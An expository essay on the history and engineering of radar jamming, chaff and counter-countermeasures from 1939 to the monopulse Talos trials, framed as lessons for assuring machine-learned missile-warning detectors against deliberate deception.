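# Electronic counter-countermeasures: designing sensors against deception, and what this offers for assuring learned missile-warning detectors

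## What a warning detector does, and what deception changes

A missile-warning detector is a sensor and its processing, which together report a missile's launch or approach. Armed forces have operated such detectors since about 1960, always against opponents who gain if a detector misses a missile in flight and sometimes gain if it raises a false alarm. Engineers call the methods of causing these errors electronic countermeasures (ECM). Electronic counter-countermeasures (ECCM) are the design features and tactics that keep a sensor useful despite them. Both began with radar, which finds objects by transmitting radio pulses and timing the echoes, and later spread to infrared sensors, which detect heat.

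### Two families of detector

Strategic detectors warn a state of missile attack. Satellites carry infrared sensors that look for the hot exhaust of a rising missile. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022) lists one such constellation, the US Space Based Infrared System, among the satellite programmes for surveillance and early warning. Large ground radars detect the missile later, once it climbs above their horizon, and measure its path. An intercontinental missile flies for about half an hour, so officers have some minutes to compare the infrared and radar evidence and judge whether the report is true. They need this time because a false alarm that reaches commanders as a report of attack (a false warning) could lead them to launch missiles of their own.

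Tactical detectors warn an aircraft of missiles, using small ultraviolet or infrared sensors on the airframe. These sensors look for the missile itself, which is often heat-seeking and transmits nothing that a radio receiver could pick up. According to the Naval Air Warfare Center Weapons Division's *Electronic Warfare and Radar Systems Engineering Handbook* (2012), the system must detect the missile, alert the crew and cue a countermeasure such as a flare, and the time between launch and impact can be very short. Nobody therefore has time to review the detector's declaration. A false alarm wastes some flares and reduces the crew's confidence in the equipment, but a missed missile can destroy the aircraft.

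In both families, the sensor delivers a stream of measurements, and a rule determines whether they trigger a warning. Traditionally, engineers wrote that rule. For a satellite, it might require a bright point to exceed a certain intensity, persist over several scans and move as a rocket moves. For an aircraft sensor, it might require a point of light to brighten as an approaching exhaust plume does. A learned detector uses a rule that a machine-learning procedure fitted to recorded examples, while the telescope, antenna and receiver stay the same. On the satellite, this rule separates launches from fires and sunlit cloud; on the ground radar, it separates a warhead's echo from satellites, debris and interference; and on the aircraft, it separates a missile from gunfire and hot chimneys.

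Learned detectors are attractive because nobody can write down in advance everything that looks a little like a missile. Similar work is well under way for radar in general. *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* (Calatrava, Tang and Closas, 2025) lists several types of neural network, which are models with many adjustable parameters, among the proposed ways to recognise false echoes.

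### The threshold and its two errors

However the rule was produced, its last step is usually a comparison. In the simplest radar, the receiver's output is a fluctuating amplitude, which the processor compares with a threshold set high enough to exclude most noise. According to the textbook *Radar System Performance Modeling*, both the noise and the target's echo vary at random, so noise will occasionally cross the threshold and an echo will occasionally fall short of it. Another textbook passage, *Detection and False-Alarm Probabilities*, describes four possible outcomes. If a target is present, the output either crosses the threshold (a correct detection) or does not (a missed detection). If no target is present, a crossing is a false alarm, and an output that stays below the threshold requires no action.

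Two probabilities describe the performance of such a detector. The false-alarm probability is the chance that noise alone crosses the threshold, and the detection probability is the chance that a real echo does. The missed-detection probability is one minus the detection probability. J. I. Marcum worked out how the two are related in papers from 1947 and 1948, which expressed the detection probability as a function of the signal-to-noise ratio. Fehlner, a later radar analyst, judged that the papers had proved definitive over time.

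For ordinary receiver noise the false-alarm half of the theory fits on one line. The noise is the sum of a great many small random voltages, and its amplitude follows what statisticians call a Rayleigh distribution. If σ measures the strength of the noise (strictly, the standard deviation of each of its two components) and T is the threshold, then

P(false alarm) = exp(−T²/2σ²).

Suppose a designer wants a false-alarm probability of one in a million for each comparison. Solving for T gives σ√(2 ln 10⁶), or about 5.26σ. Even with this high threshold, false alarms are frequent because the radar makes so many comparisons. It sorts echoes by their delay into range cells, the smallest steps of distance it can tell apart. In the Naval Air Warfare Center Weapons Division's example, a radar with a resolution of 50 yards and a reach of 60,000 yards has 1,200 range cells in each direction. If the radar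 points its beam in about 830 directions, it has about a million cells to check. Checking them all every 10 seconds produces an average of one false alarm per scan, or about 8,640 a day.

No warning centre could work like that. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but the radar would also miss more missiles. Every detector faces this trade-off when the signal and noise are fixed. For example, at a threshold of 5.26σ, the radar has a 90% chance of detecting a steady echo with an amplitude of about 6.5σ. Reducing the false-alarm probability to one in a trillion would require a threshold of 7.43σ, which is higher than the echo itself, and the chance of detection would drop below 20%.

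A much better option is to leave the threshold at 5.26σ and require a crossing in the same cell on two successive scans. Noise on one scan is independent of noise on the next, so the two false-alarm probabilities multiply, again to one in a million million, and the radar averages one false alarm in roughly four months. The probability that the echo crosses the threshold on both scans is still 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. The handbook term for this kind of radar process is "coincidence detector".

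This calculation somewhat overstates how well real radars perform, because a missile moves between scans and the second echo may fall in any of many neighbouring cells. If the radar accepts an echo in any of a hundred cells, chance agreements return to nearly one a day and it needs a third look. Each look also takes time, which a strategic radar usually has but an aircraft under attack does not.

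A learned detector still involves this trade-off. It typically reduces its input to a score, and someone must choose the score above which it declares a missile. But no theory gives the distribution of a neural network's scores over fires, clouds and chimneys, so engineers cannot calculate the false-alarm probability from a formula and must estimate it by counting false alarms on harmless examples. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the probability is below one in a million, they would need about three million independent harmless examples with no false alarms, and the result would hold only for scenes drawn from the same source as the examples.

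### Jamming, spoofing and decoys

The calculation so far has not included an opponent. The simplest thing an opponent can do is jam, which means transmitting energy that hides real signals by raising the noise in the receiver. For example, an aircraft can broadcast radio noise on the radar's frequency. The aircraft's signal travels only one way, while the radar's pulse must travel out and back, so a fairly modest transmitter can drown out the echo of a powerful radar.

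By this formula, if the jammer doubles the noise power and the threshold stays fixed, the false-alarm probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, and each scan yields a thousand false alarms instead of one. *Countermeasures*, a chapter of a US Navy textbook, warns that the false alarms can become intolerable and can overload the computer that processes the radar's output. If the threshold rises in step with the noise, as it does automatically in many later radars, the false-alarm rate returns to its old level, but the radar detects the 6.5σ echo only about three times in ten, instead of nine. The jammer benefits in both cases, but its noise also appears on the operator's display as a bright line in the jammer's direction. The operator then knows that something hostile is out there and roughly where to look, but not how far away it is.

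Spoofing is quieter. It means feeding a sensor a false signal that passes for a real one. In the standard example, equipment on an aircraft receives the radar's pulse, holds it for a moment and sends back a copy. The copy arrives late, and the radar, which measures distance by delay, places a target farther away than the aircraft really is. The false echo need not be stronger than the true one. As Calatrava and colleagues point out, it has only to cross the detection threshold. They write the signal that reaches the radar as

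r(t) = Σ Aᵢ s(t − τᵢ) exp[j(2πfᵢt + φᵢ)] + η(t),

where s is the transmitted pulse and η is noise. Each term in the sum is one echo, with its own strength A, delay τ, phase φ and frequency shift f (the Doppler shift, which reveals speed). The first term is the real target and all the others are false ones. Nothing in the form of the equation tells them apart. They differ only in their numbers, and the opponent sets the numbers of every term but the first.

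A decoy is an object or transmitter that draws a sensor away from the real target or imitates it. Chaff, the oldest kind of radar decoy, consists of thin metal strips about half a radar wavelength long, which reflect radio waves efficiently. According to figures in *Countermeasures*, a tenth of a pound of chaff returns as large an echo as a big bomber. Flares are decoys for heat-seeking missiles.

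All of these are ECM. An example of ECCM is using speed to tell an aircraft from chaff. Air resistance stops chaff almost at once after release, leaving it hanging nearly still while the aircraft flies on. A radar that measures speed by the Doppler shift can therefore discard the slow echoes and keep tracking an aircraft inside the cloud, provided that the aircraft is moving towards or away from the radar. The defence works because it relies on a physical difference that the opponent cannot easily remove, but it fails where that difference is small. Ships move so slowly that the same radars have trouble separating them from chaff, which is why navies still fire chaff to protect them.

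The current US terms for ECM and ECCM are, roughly, electronic attack and electronic protection. The Naval Air Warfare Center Weapons Division treats the terms in each pair as similar. IEEE's overview *Electronic Warfare* adds electronic support, which covers listening for emissions and identifying them, and counts the three as the pillars of the field. Most of the technical literature uses the older names, which are also clearer for discussing a sensor's resistance to deception.

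### Chance and choice

The two-look rule depends entirely on the assumption that errors on successive looks are independent. Receiver noise crosses the threshold twice running in the same cell about once in a trillion tries. A spoofer breaks the assumption by answering every pulse with the same delay, which puts a false echo in that cell on every scan, so further looks don't help reject it. If the radar checks for motion, the spoofer can change the delay a little each time so that the false target moves at a believable speed.

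Engineers can measure the rate of random failures, such as noise spikes or worn-out components. They run enough units for enough hours, count the failures, and use the count to forecast the next year's failures, provided conditions stay much the same. Deception has no such rate, because an opponent studies the detector and looks for the input it handles worst. Suppose a detector errs on one in a million of the scenes it meets in ordinary service. An opponent who discovers such a scene and can reproduce it can cause the error whenever it is useful. The one-in-a-million figure would still be correct for ordinary service, but it would not measure how the detector performs under attack.

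Past experience of deception is also a poor guide to future deception. According to *Countermeasures*, each new system prompts a counter, and each counter prompts another, so any technique is superior only for a limited time. A long period without a successful deception may mean that the detector is robust, or that nobody has yet had enough reason to try.

Civil safety standards recognise design mistakes as a separate kind of failure, one that recurs whenever the triggering conditions do. In civil settings, generally no one is trying to create those conditions, but an opponent is. A software flaw that is a rare nuisance in a factory can therefore be one that an attacker exploits reliably.

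An opponent's ability to deceive a radar is limited. An aircraft can carry only so much jamming power, a spoofer needs to know much about how the radar transmits and scans, and chaff inevitably slows down. ECCM engineers therefore do not promise immunity. The aim set out in the Navy chapter is to make effective countermeasures prohibitively expensive for the enemy. A claim to have met that aim concerns a particular opponent with particular means, and engineers can debate and test it.

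According to the same chapter, a skilled operator is the most important counter-countermeasure, because a person can adapt to an unfamiliar form of interference, while an automatic processor can cope only with the kinds of jamming its designers already knew. Those processors followed rules that engineers had written. A learned detector is supposed to do better, since a rule fitted to data should carry over to cases nobody listed. But its data are recordings, and no recording contains a trick that an opponent has yet to invent. It is not obvious whether such a detector would respond to a new deception more like the old processor or more like the operator.

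Anyone who buys or commands a missile-warning detector needs assurance before relying on it. Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify relying on a system for a stated use, which for missile warning includes use against an opponent. Two bodies of practice can help. ECCM engineers have designed and tested sensors since the Second World War on the assumption that someone will jam, spoof and decoy them. Functional safety, the civil discipline for electronic and programmable equipment on which lives depend, developed around unintended failures in equipment and software, and has worked out in detail what evidence a builder must produce. Which gives better grounds for trusting a missile-warning detector whose behaviour is learned from data?

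## 1939–1960: Jamming, chaff and countermeasures answered one at a time

Radio jamming is older than radar. *The Evolution of Electronic Warfare Equipment and Techniques in the USA* (Price, 1985) traces American jamming to the America's Cup yacht race of 1901. Jamming became a continuous contest between engineers in 1940, when German bombers began following radio beams to find British cities at night.

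### The battle of the beams

The first German system, Knickebein ("crooked leg"), used the same method as the beams that guided airliners down in bad weather. A ground station sent out two narrow beams side by side, one carrying Morse dots and the other Morse dashes. Where they overlapped, in a lane 0.3 degrees wide, the dots filled the gaps between the dashes and the pilot heard a steady note. He flew along the lane until it crossed a second one from another station, then released his bombs.

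A Royal Air Force (RAF) aircraft found one of these lanes on 21 June 1940. The lane ran across Derby, where Rolls-Royce made aircraft engines, according to ibiblio's *The Blitz*, a chapter of the RAF's official history. British engineers turned hospital diathermy sets, which warm the body with radio waves, into 150-watt jammers, and then built a 500-watt model called Aspirin. Aspirin broadcast extra dashes on the German frequencies, so a pilot in the steady lane would hear dashes and turn out of it.

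Aspirin was as powerful as the German transmitter, but it radiated in every direction, while Knickebein's aerial, 315 feet across, concentrated its power along the beam. In a paper for the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 28* (2003), the historian Alfred Price reported that German airmen had told him they could usually hear the beam quite easily through the jamming. Most of them still stopped following the beams over England, because the jamming proved that the British knew where the beams ran, and the crews feared that night fighters would be waiting there.

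Other accounts credit the British with more. The official history describes equipment that broadened or "bent" the beams, and the USAF Test Pilot School's *Electronic Combat Systems* (1989) says British transmitters bent them so well that few bombs hit their assigned targets for two months. Price denied that anyone bent a beam on purpose, and what the crews told him about hearing the beams is hard to reconcile with the stronger claim.

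The next German system, X-Gerät, worked at higher frequencies, and a single unit, Kampfgruppe 100, used it to mark targets for the other bombers. The British had a jammer for it, Bromide, in place on the night of 14 November 1940, when the unit led the raid on Coventry that killed several hundred people. Bromide had no effect because its designers had given it the 1,500-hertz tone of Knickebein. The new beams used a 2,000-hertz tone, and filters in the German receivers blocked the jammer's tone.

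Engineers corrected the tone after examining a captured receiver. When later raids did less concentrated damage, British intelligence concluded that the correction had worked. Price believed this too, until he went to a reunion of Kampfgruppe 100 and found that none of the half-dozen radio operators he asked could remember any such jamming. The officer who had set up the beams explained that the designers of X-Gerät had expected jamming, so before each raid the Germans switched on false beams for the British to jam, and turned on the real ones only minutes before the first bombers arrived. Memories decades old are weak evidence, but Price found only four occasions of effective jamming in the unit's raid reports. He attributed the destruction of Coventry to a full moon, a clear sky, weak gun defences and many timber buildings. Weather and the choice of target explained most of the later fall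 in German success, which the British had taken as proof that their fix worked.

German engineers jammed British navigation in turn. Bomber crews used a system called Gee, which fixed their position from the arrival times of pulses sent by ground stations. Jack Furner, a navigator at the time, recalled in the same journal that by mid-1943 the jamming began long before his aircraft reached its target. Changing the frequency that July helped for a while.

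### Chaff over Hamburg

Chaff, which the British called Window and the Germans called Düppel, works by resonance. A passing radio wave pushes the electrons in a metal strip back and forth. In a strip half a wavelength long, a disturbance takes half a cycle to travel from end to end, so each new push arrives in step with the electrons' existing motion. A strong current builds up, and the strip radiates like a small aerial.

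The most important radar to deceive was the Würzburg, which aimed German anti-aircraft guns. It worked at a wavelength of 53.6 centimetres, according to the web article *Düppel considerations*, so the ideal strip was half that length, about 27 centimetres. Engineers measure the size of an echo by radar cross-section, the area that would return the same echo if it scattered all the power falling on it equally in every direction. A tumbling half-wave strip has an average cross-section of about 0.15 of the wavelength squared, or 0.04 square metres here. Two thousand strips together have a cross-section of more than 80 square metres, which is consistent with Furner's statement that this many looked like one heavy bomber to a Würzburg operator.

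American theorists worked out which shape of foil gives the largest echo for its weight. According to Price, L. J. Chu calculated the scattering from foil of various shapes for the Radio Research Laboratory at Harvard, which developed American jammers. The astronomer Fred Whipple then noticed that Chu's formulas implied thin, resonant strips were best, and British tests confirmed it. An American bundle of 1943 held 3,600 strips and weighed three ounces.

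Britain and Germany both understood chaff well before they used it, but each held back for fear that the other would copy it. German engineers investigated it in 1940, found it alarmingly effective and suppressed the results. Spartacus Educational's *Metallised Strips* explains that the British government feared Germany would copy the strips and blind British radar. RAF Fighter Command objected to their use until it had evidence that its new airborne radar could work despite chaff. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Operation Gomorrah*, the RAF had Window, the British name for chaff, for more than a year before using it.

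On the night of 24 July 1943, 791 bombers flew to Hamburg, each dropping a bundle of 2,000 chaff strips every minute. Searchlights swung aimlessly, and the gunners switched from aimed fire to barrages. The RAF lost 12 aircraft, or 1.5 per cent; the USAF Test Pilot School puts the earlier loss rate at 5.4 per cent. The RAF lost 17 and 27 aircraft in two more raids by forces of similar size over the following five nights. The attacks on the city killed between 40,000 and 50,000 people, according to the New Zealand war history published online by NZETC.

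Losses soon rose. By Furner's account, the RAF lost 40 of 600 aircraft over Peenemünde and about 600 in some 10,000 sorties during the Battle of Berlin that winter. Berlin lay much deeper in Germany than Hamburg, so these figures do not measure how much less effective chaff had become, but the German defences had changed. Ground controllers stopped steering each night fighter to its bomber and let the pilots hunt more freely. The Germans also replaced the fighters' 490-megahertz Lichtenstein radar with the SN-2, which worked near 90 megahertz. Half a wavelength at that frequency is about 1.7 metres, so strips cut for the Würzburg hardly resonate.

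The change of radar also defeated a jammer that had not yet gone into service. The Harvard laboratory had built Tuba, a ground transmitter weighing more than 170 tons, to blind Lichtenstein from the English coast. By the time Tuba was working in 1944, Lichtenstein had almost disappeared from front-line units. The RAF used Tuba during many raids that year, but Price found no evidence in the surviving German records that the Germans noticed it.

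### Picking aircraft out of chaff

German engineers relied mainly on the difference in speed to tell aircraft from foil. The Doppler shift of an echo is 2v/λ, where v is the speed towards the radar and λ is the wavelength. An aircraft approaching a Würzburg radar at 100 metres a second produces a shift of about 370 hertz, while foil drifting towards it on a wind of 10 metres a second produces about 37 hertz.

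To measure such a small shift on a 560-megahertz signal, the modification called Würzlaus locked a small oscillator to the transmitter, which gave the receiver a steady reference to compare with each echo. Echoes from a motionless object all arrive at the same point in the reference wave's cycle. The Würzburg sent 3,750 pulses a second, so an aircraft at 100 metres a second moved 2.7 centimetres between pulses, which shifted its echo by about a tenth of a cycle from one pulse to the next. When the receiver combined echo and reference, the aircraft's signal fluttered while the foil's stayed nearly constant.

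A second modification, Nürnberg, helped operators distinguish aircraft from foil by their propellers. Turning blades reflect more at some angles than at others, so an aircraft's echo varies in strength at the rate the blades pass. Nürnberg converted this variation into sound, and the operator listened through headphones for a hum that foil does not produce.

These devices came quickly. In June 1945 Allied engineers reported what captured German officers and scientists had told them, and Price reprints much of the report. It says that two scientists invented Würzlaus within two weeks of the Hamburg raid, that 60 per cent of all Würzburgs had both devices within three months, and that the Germans had never considered a defence against chaff before the raid. *Düppel considerations* contradicts this last claim with a wartime German timetable, in which officials call for countermeasures in October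 1942 and a test station recommends a Doppler method in January 1943. The idea was probably ready, but secrecy had kept it out of the field.

The results were modest. Under ideal conditions, Würzlaus could follow an aircraft through foil whose echo was three times as strong as the aircraft's, but it needed skilled tuning and worked less well when wind moved the foil. Nürnberg could not give directions accurate enough for gunnery, so crews used it to stay roughly on a target until a gap opened in the cloud. All the devices shortened the radar's range, according to *RCM (also known ECM) versus Wurzburg (Würzburg)*, a transcription of articles from a restricted American wartime magazine. Allied analysts at first dismissed the devices for that reason, until prisoners taken in Normandy said they were of real value.

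A later device, K-Laus, separated Doppler frequencies much better and could follow an aircraft through foil 15 to 20 times as strong. Two gun batteries that tried it at Hanover shot down 12 aircraft in two months, when a normal pair would usually have shot down none. But only about 125 radars had it by the end of the war, and it was very sensitive to noise jamming, which by then accompanied nearly every American raid.

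### Noise jamming and burn-through

Whether noise jamming succeeds is a question of power. When the target carries its own jammer, the ratio of echo to jamming in the radar's receiver is

S/J = Pt·Gt·σ·Bj / (4π·Pj·Gj·R²·Br).

Here Pt is the radar's transmitter power, and Gt is its antenna gain, which is how many times more strongly it radiates along the beam than if it spread its power evenly in all directions. The target's radar cross-section is σ, and its distance from the radar is R. Pj is the jammer's power, and Gj is its antenna gain towards the radar. The jammer spreads its noise over a frequency band of width Bj, and the receiver accepts a band of width Br, so only a fraction Br/Bj of the noise gets in.

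The R² arises because the echo travels out and back, so its power falls as 1/R⁴, while the jamming travels one way and its power falls as 1/R². The jammer's advantage therefore shrinks as the aircraft approaches.

Take a radar of 1 megawatt with a gain of 1,000, a target of 10 square metres, a jammer for which Pj·Gj is 1 kilowatt, and noise spread over ten times the receiver's band. Then

S/J = 10¹¹ / (4π × 10³ × R²),

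which reaches 1 when R is about 2.8 kilometres. Engineers call this the burn-through range. At 20 kilometres the jamming is still some 50 times stronger than the echo. Even a ratio of 1 is less than it sounds. The echo of 6.5σ in the earlier threshold example (where σ stood for the noise, not the target) has about 21 times the power of the noise, and the aircraft would have to come within roughly 600 metres to produce such a ratio on one pulse. Radars make up much of the difference by adding many pulses together.

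If the jammer has to cover a hundred times the receiver's band instead of ten, the burn-through range increases to about 8.9 kilometres. The radar would need ten times the transmitter power to achieve the same increase. Spreading radars across more frequencies was therefore the more practical remedy, and German engineers had planned for it since February 1942, when British paratroopers carried off a Würzburg radar from the French coast.

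The Americans jammed the Würzburg radar with a transmitter called Carpet. One version radiated 20 watts, while the radar transmitted 7 to 11 kilowatts. In Carpet's first four raids, in October 1943, the two bomber groups that carried it lost 7.5 per cent of their aircraft, and the other groups lost 12.6 per cent. Carpet cannot have caused all of that difference, because it had no effect on fighters, which were then shooting down more bombers than the guns were.

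The original Würzburgs all worked between 553 and 566 megahertz, and 20 aircraft with their jammers tuned half a megahertz apart could cover that band. German engineers added a lower band and a modification called Wismar, which let a good crew change frequency within a band in under a minute. On average, the crew could then track for about three minutes before the jamming caught up. But changing frequency upset the delicate tuning of Würzlaus, so a crew that escaped the jamming lost much of its protection against chaff, which the Americans were using at the same time. Tastlaus, a replacement for Würzlaus that needed no retuning, reached the field in quantity only in November 1944.

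By then, some American bombers carried a receiver and an operator who tuned jammers to whichever radars were strongest, while other aircraft covered the busiest parts of the band. In one bomb group, losses to anti-aircraft fire fell from 2.55 per cent in July 1944, with fixed tuning, to 0.4 per cent in August. The transcriber of the magazine article doubts that the drop shows much, since Germany's situation was changing fast that summer. A sharp increase in the number of jammers in October 1944 took the Germans by surprise.

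The 1945 report estimated that chaff and noise together cut radar-controlled fire to about a quarter of its normal effectiveness. This figure is an average of prisoners' guesses, which varied enormously. Five Würzburg operators said they could never track through the jamming, and one said he managed it 80 per cent of the time. Ammunition figures also suggest that jamming made the guns less effective. A general responsible for guns around Berlin considered 800 shells per aircraft a good record in early 1945, but the figure rose to about 3,000 in bad conditions, and he blamed the increase mainly on jamming.

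German experts saw only two remedies that did not need long development: a still wider spread of frequencies (Bj in the formula) and more transmitter power (Pt). They opened a third band, which gave some relief, but never finished a planned 1-megawatt Würzburg. With roughly a hundred times the power, it would have burned through the jamming at about ten times the distance.

Moving radars to much higher frequencies was a better answer. Early in 1943 the Germans captured a British radar that worked at about 3,300 megahertz, far above the reach of Carpet and of strips cut for the Würzburg, and they set out to build gun radars at similar frequencies. Price attributes the delay that followed to constant emergency work on older sets. A single station of the new type, near Berlin, went into action in January 1945. The Allies had made the same change a year earlier at Anzio in Italy, where German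 chaff and jamming had crippled an older American gun radar. They patched its receivers, but the arrival of 20 microwave sets restored the defences.

### Conical scan and its weakness

To hit an aircraft, a gun or missile needs its direction to a small fraction of a degree, and a radar beam is usually several degrees wide. The later Würzburgs, and most tracking radars of the next 15 years, got round this by conical scanning. The antenna points its beam slightly to one side of its central axis and spins the beam around that axis, 25 times a second in the Würzburg. A target exactly on the axis returns a steady echo. If the target is a little above the axis, its echo swells each time the beam passes the top of its circle and fades at the bottom. For a small error the strength of the signal is

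A(t) = A₀[1 + kε cos(ωt − φ)],

where ε is the angle between target and axis, φ is the direction of that error around the circle, ω is the scan rate, and k expresses how steeply the beam weakens away from its centre. The depth of the variation gives the size of the error and the timing of the peak gives its direction. The tracker compares the signal with a reference locked to the spinning beam, works out how far to move up or down and left or right, and turns the antenna until the variation disappears.

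All of this assumes that the target's own signal is steady. Suppose that the aircraft carries a jammer stronger than its echo, and that the jammer varies its power by a fraction m at the scan rate. The radar now receives approximately

A(t) = A₀[1 + kε cos(ωt − φ) + m cos(ωt − ψ)],

where ψ marks the timing of the jammer's peaks. Both variations have the same frequency, and the tracker responds to their sum. It turns the antenna until the sum is zero, which happens when the axis points away from the target by an angle m/k. If an error of one degree changes the signal by half and the jammer varies its power by a quarter, the antenna settles half a degree off, or 87 metres wide of an aircraft 10 kilometres away. If m is larger than any variation the beam itself can produce, there is no balance point, and the antenna swings on until it loses the target.

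The jammer does not need to match the scan rate exactly. If it runs at 25.5 cycles a second and the radar scans at 25, the direction of the false error rotates steadily through a full circle every two seconds, slowly enough for the antenna to follow. If the jammer's rate is far from the scan rate, the false errors average out before the antenna can respond.

### A separate fix for every jammer

After the war the US Navy had the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University develop anti-aircraft missiles for its ships. Hyatt's *Fleet Air Defense* (1992) gives the laboratory's own account of how the missiles fared against jamming. The Terrier and Tartar missiles that homed on radar echoes found the target's direction by conical scan. The Talos missile used a related method that also depended on how the signal changed over time.

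The designers dealt first with plain noise. When a missile detected steady jamming, it stopped searching for the echo and steered towards the jammer instead, a mode called home-on-jam. This worked well because an aircraft transmitting noise is easy to steer towards. Jammer designers responded by varying the noise. Variation near the scan rate disrupted the missile's direction-finding, as described above. Switching the jammer on and off interfered with the missile's guidance in other ways.

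One of these involved the receiver's gain control, which turns the amplification down for strong signals and up for weak ones. If the jammer blinked at about the speed of the gain control, each burst found the amplification too high and overloaded the receiver, and each pause found it too low to pick up the echo. A faster gain control might have kept up with the jammer, but it would also have smoothed away the rise and fall that the missile used to work out the signal's direction. Home-on-jam had a similar flaw. In some missiles, separate circuits handled the echo and the jamming, and each took time to lock on. A jammer that went on and off at the right rate kept the missile switching between them, with little or no guidance from either.

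Engineers added special logic for each of these jammer variations. Hyatt calls this "an exercise in futility" and says the fixes often caused more problems than they solved. He was writing in the laboratory's own journal, and his story leads up to the laboratory's later success. But if he had been writing to flatter the laboratory, he would have played down this failure by missile designers in what was then its main programme.

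Hyatt compares the delay to hunters who keep "shooting behind the rabbit". Across the Defense Department, designers commonly put off dealing with jamming until late in a project, waited for a new threat to appear, and then had to build the reply around existing equipment. The reply recognised only the jammer that had prompted it. It didn't fix the weakness that all the jammers exploited: the missile took its direction from changes in signal strength over time, which the jammer could control. A defence of this kind fails against the next variation, and the same pattern recurred half a century later when researchers tried to protect machine-learning systems from deceptive inputs. The remedy for missiles was monopulse, which compares several beams at the same instant, but it had to wait for smaller electronics.

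By the end of the 1950s engineers also understood that a longer list of fixes would not have been enough, because countermeasures can be combined. Hyatt gives the example of an early Navy missile that could follow an aircraft weaving from side to side. A jammer that only made the missile's guidance sluggish could not save an aircraft flying straight. Weaving and jamming together defeated the missile, even though it could have passed a separate test against each.

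## 1960–2000: Radars designed for an informed opponent

In the early 1960s the Applied Physics Laboratory stopped designing a new fix for every new jammer and set out to build a missile that would beat any jammer its target could carry, including jammers that nobody had yet designed. Its engineers now had a different kind of opponent in mind, although jamming itself was not a new concern. Merle Tuve, the laboratory's first director, had included a jamming task on an organisation chart he scribbled in April 1942. The missiles of the 1950s nevertheless still took their direction from a signal that a jammer could distort.

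### The responsive threat

The laboratory called its doctrine the "responsive threat", which Hyatt explains in the words of a colleague, Alvin Eaton. A major new weapon changes the threat it will face in a fairly predictable way, because the adversary learns about it and develops countermeasures and tactics in response. The designer's job is to work out what an informed enemy could reasonably do with its resources. Hyatt stresses the word "informed". Designers should assume that the enemy will know a system's important characteristics well before it enters service, since engineers publish, companies trade, and armed forces test their equipment in the open.

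Designers should therefore look first for a design whose performance depends as little as possible on what the adversary does. If they cannot find one, they should combine complementary sensors and modes until a countermeasure becomes too expensive or too risky to use.

The Defense Department also looked ahead, but its analysts projected which threats were "technologically feasible", and Hyatt thought this could lead to wrong answers. A forecast of that kind starts from the general state of jammer technology. Eaton's approach starts from the weak points of the system on the drawing board, because an informed enemy would start there too. A cheap jammer that exploits one missile's scan rate might never appear in a general forecast. (US acquisition documents later took up much the same idea as the "reactive threat".)

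Eaton assumed an adversary limited by its own technology, resources and way of fighting, and Hyatt limits the designer to what time and money allow. Someone therefore has to judge what the enemy can do within its limits. If that judgement is wrong, the defence would be designed for the wrong opponent, however well argued it is.

The laboratory's engineers had some experience as attackers. Early in the Vietnam war, the Defense Department asked them for a countermeasure to a missile system that was shooting down too many American aircraft. They used jamming to slow the system's response while the pilot flew a set manoeuvre. Much the same combination could defeat one of the Navy's own early missiles. By Hyatt's account, the Vietnamese system's effectiveness fell to near zero.

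### Monopulse and the Talos trials

A conical-scan tracker compares echoes that it received at different moments, so a jammer that varies its power between those moments changes the answer. A monopulse tracker receives through several beams at once and compares them at the same instant. Take two beams, one tilted slightly to the left of the axis and one to the right, and a target at a small angle ε to the right. If A is the strength of the signal and k expresses how steeply the beams weaken, the outputs are A(1 + kε) and A(1 − kε). Dividing their difference by their sum gives

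[A(1 + kε) − A(1 − kε)] / [A(1 + kε) + A(1 − kε)] = kε.

The signal's amplitude, A, cancels, so the opponent cannot change the measured angle by varying the jammer's power over time, however quickly, provided that the jamming and the echo come from the same place. The technique is called monopulse because one pulse is enough to find the angle.

The Talos missile compared signal phase instead of strength. It carried antennas around the front of its body, and a wave arriving at an angle β to the axis reached one antenna slightly before the opposite one. For antennas a distance d apart, the phase difference is 2πd sin β/λ. With a spacing of 60 centimetres and a wavelength of 3 centimetres, one degree of angle shifts the phase by about 126 degrees. At larger angles, the phase difference passes through several whole cycles and no longer identifies a single angle, but the missile needed only the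 rate at which the angle was changing. A missile will hit its target if the direction to the target stays constant while the distance shrinks, so the autopilot steered to hold that rate at zero.

Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had designed receivers of this kind nearly 20 years earlier, in the 1940s, but one of them needed 98 vacuum tubes, and the laboratory chose a simpler scanning system that would fit inside the missile. Solid-state electronics later made such receivers small enough for missiles.

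Simultaneous comparison was not sufficient, because a jammer designer who could no longer distort the angle would attack the other circuits. *The Talos Guidance System* (Gulick, Hyatt and Martin, 1982) describes a new receiver designed to resist such attacks. It clipped every signal to the same height, so it needed no gain control, which a blinking jammer could have upset. The missile's existing angle circuit still required a scanning signal, so the engineers generated an artificial one inside the receiver, at a rate faster than any variation that could pass through the narrow input filters. A jammer therefore could not imitate it, even if its designer knew the exact rate.

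An opponent could also break the missile's lock repeatedly and exploit the time it took to find the target again. The older seeker swept slowly through the possible Doppler frequencies, which gave it the best chance of finding a faint echo on the first pass, and it positioned the sweep entirely from memory. The new seeker swept faster. Each pass was more likely to miss a faint echo, but the passes were frequent enough that the overall chance of finding one was about the same after a second or two. The ship also sent the missile a prediction of the target's Doppler frequency, so the search no longer depended on a memory that jamming might have corrupted.

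Home-on-jam became simpler because the new seeker used the same circuits to steer towards any signal from a single point ahead, whether echo or jamming. The only part specific to home-on-jam was a timer that delayed homing on a jammer, so that the missile would not immediately chase a distant one. An aircraft that jams such a missile helps it to steer, so the opponent can no longer jam safely.

According to Gulick and colleagues, the aim was to win any one-on-one encounter even if the jammer's designer had "full knowledge" of the guidance system. To test this, the countermeasures group at the Naval Ordnance Laboratory in Corona, California, spent several years running hardware-in-the-loop trials, in which a real seeker receives artificial echoes and jamming while a simulation calculates how the missile would fly. The group used newly assembled jamming equipment that could produce new waveforms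 based on detailed knowledge of the design. It took most of its measurements at the settings that stressed the seeker most, such as those that forced it to keep switching between echo and jammer. In 1992 Hyatt still knew of no variation in amplitude, frequency or phase that would have defeated the system, even when combined with a manoeuvre.

The Navy also fired missiles at jamming targets. Nine monopulse missiles flew successfully against a wide range of countermeasures, and six scored direct hits. In both laboratory and flight tests, miss distances were smaller against jamming targets than against non-jamming ones. This is because a jammer acts as a beacon, whereas an ordinary echo comes from many parts of an aircraft at once, so its apparent centre wanders.

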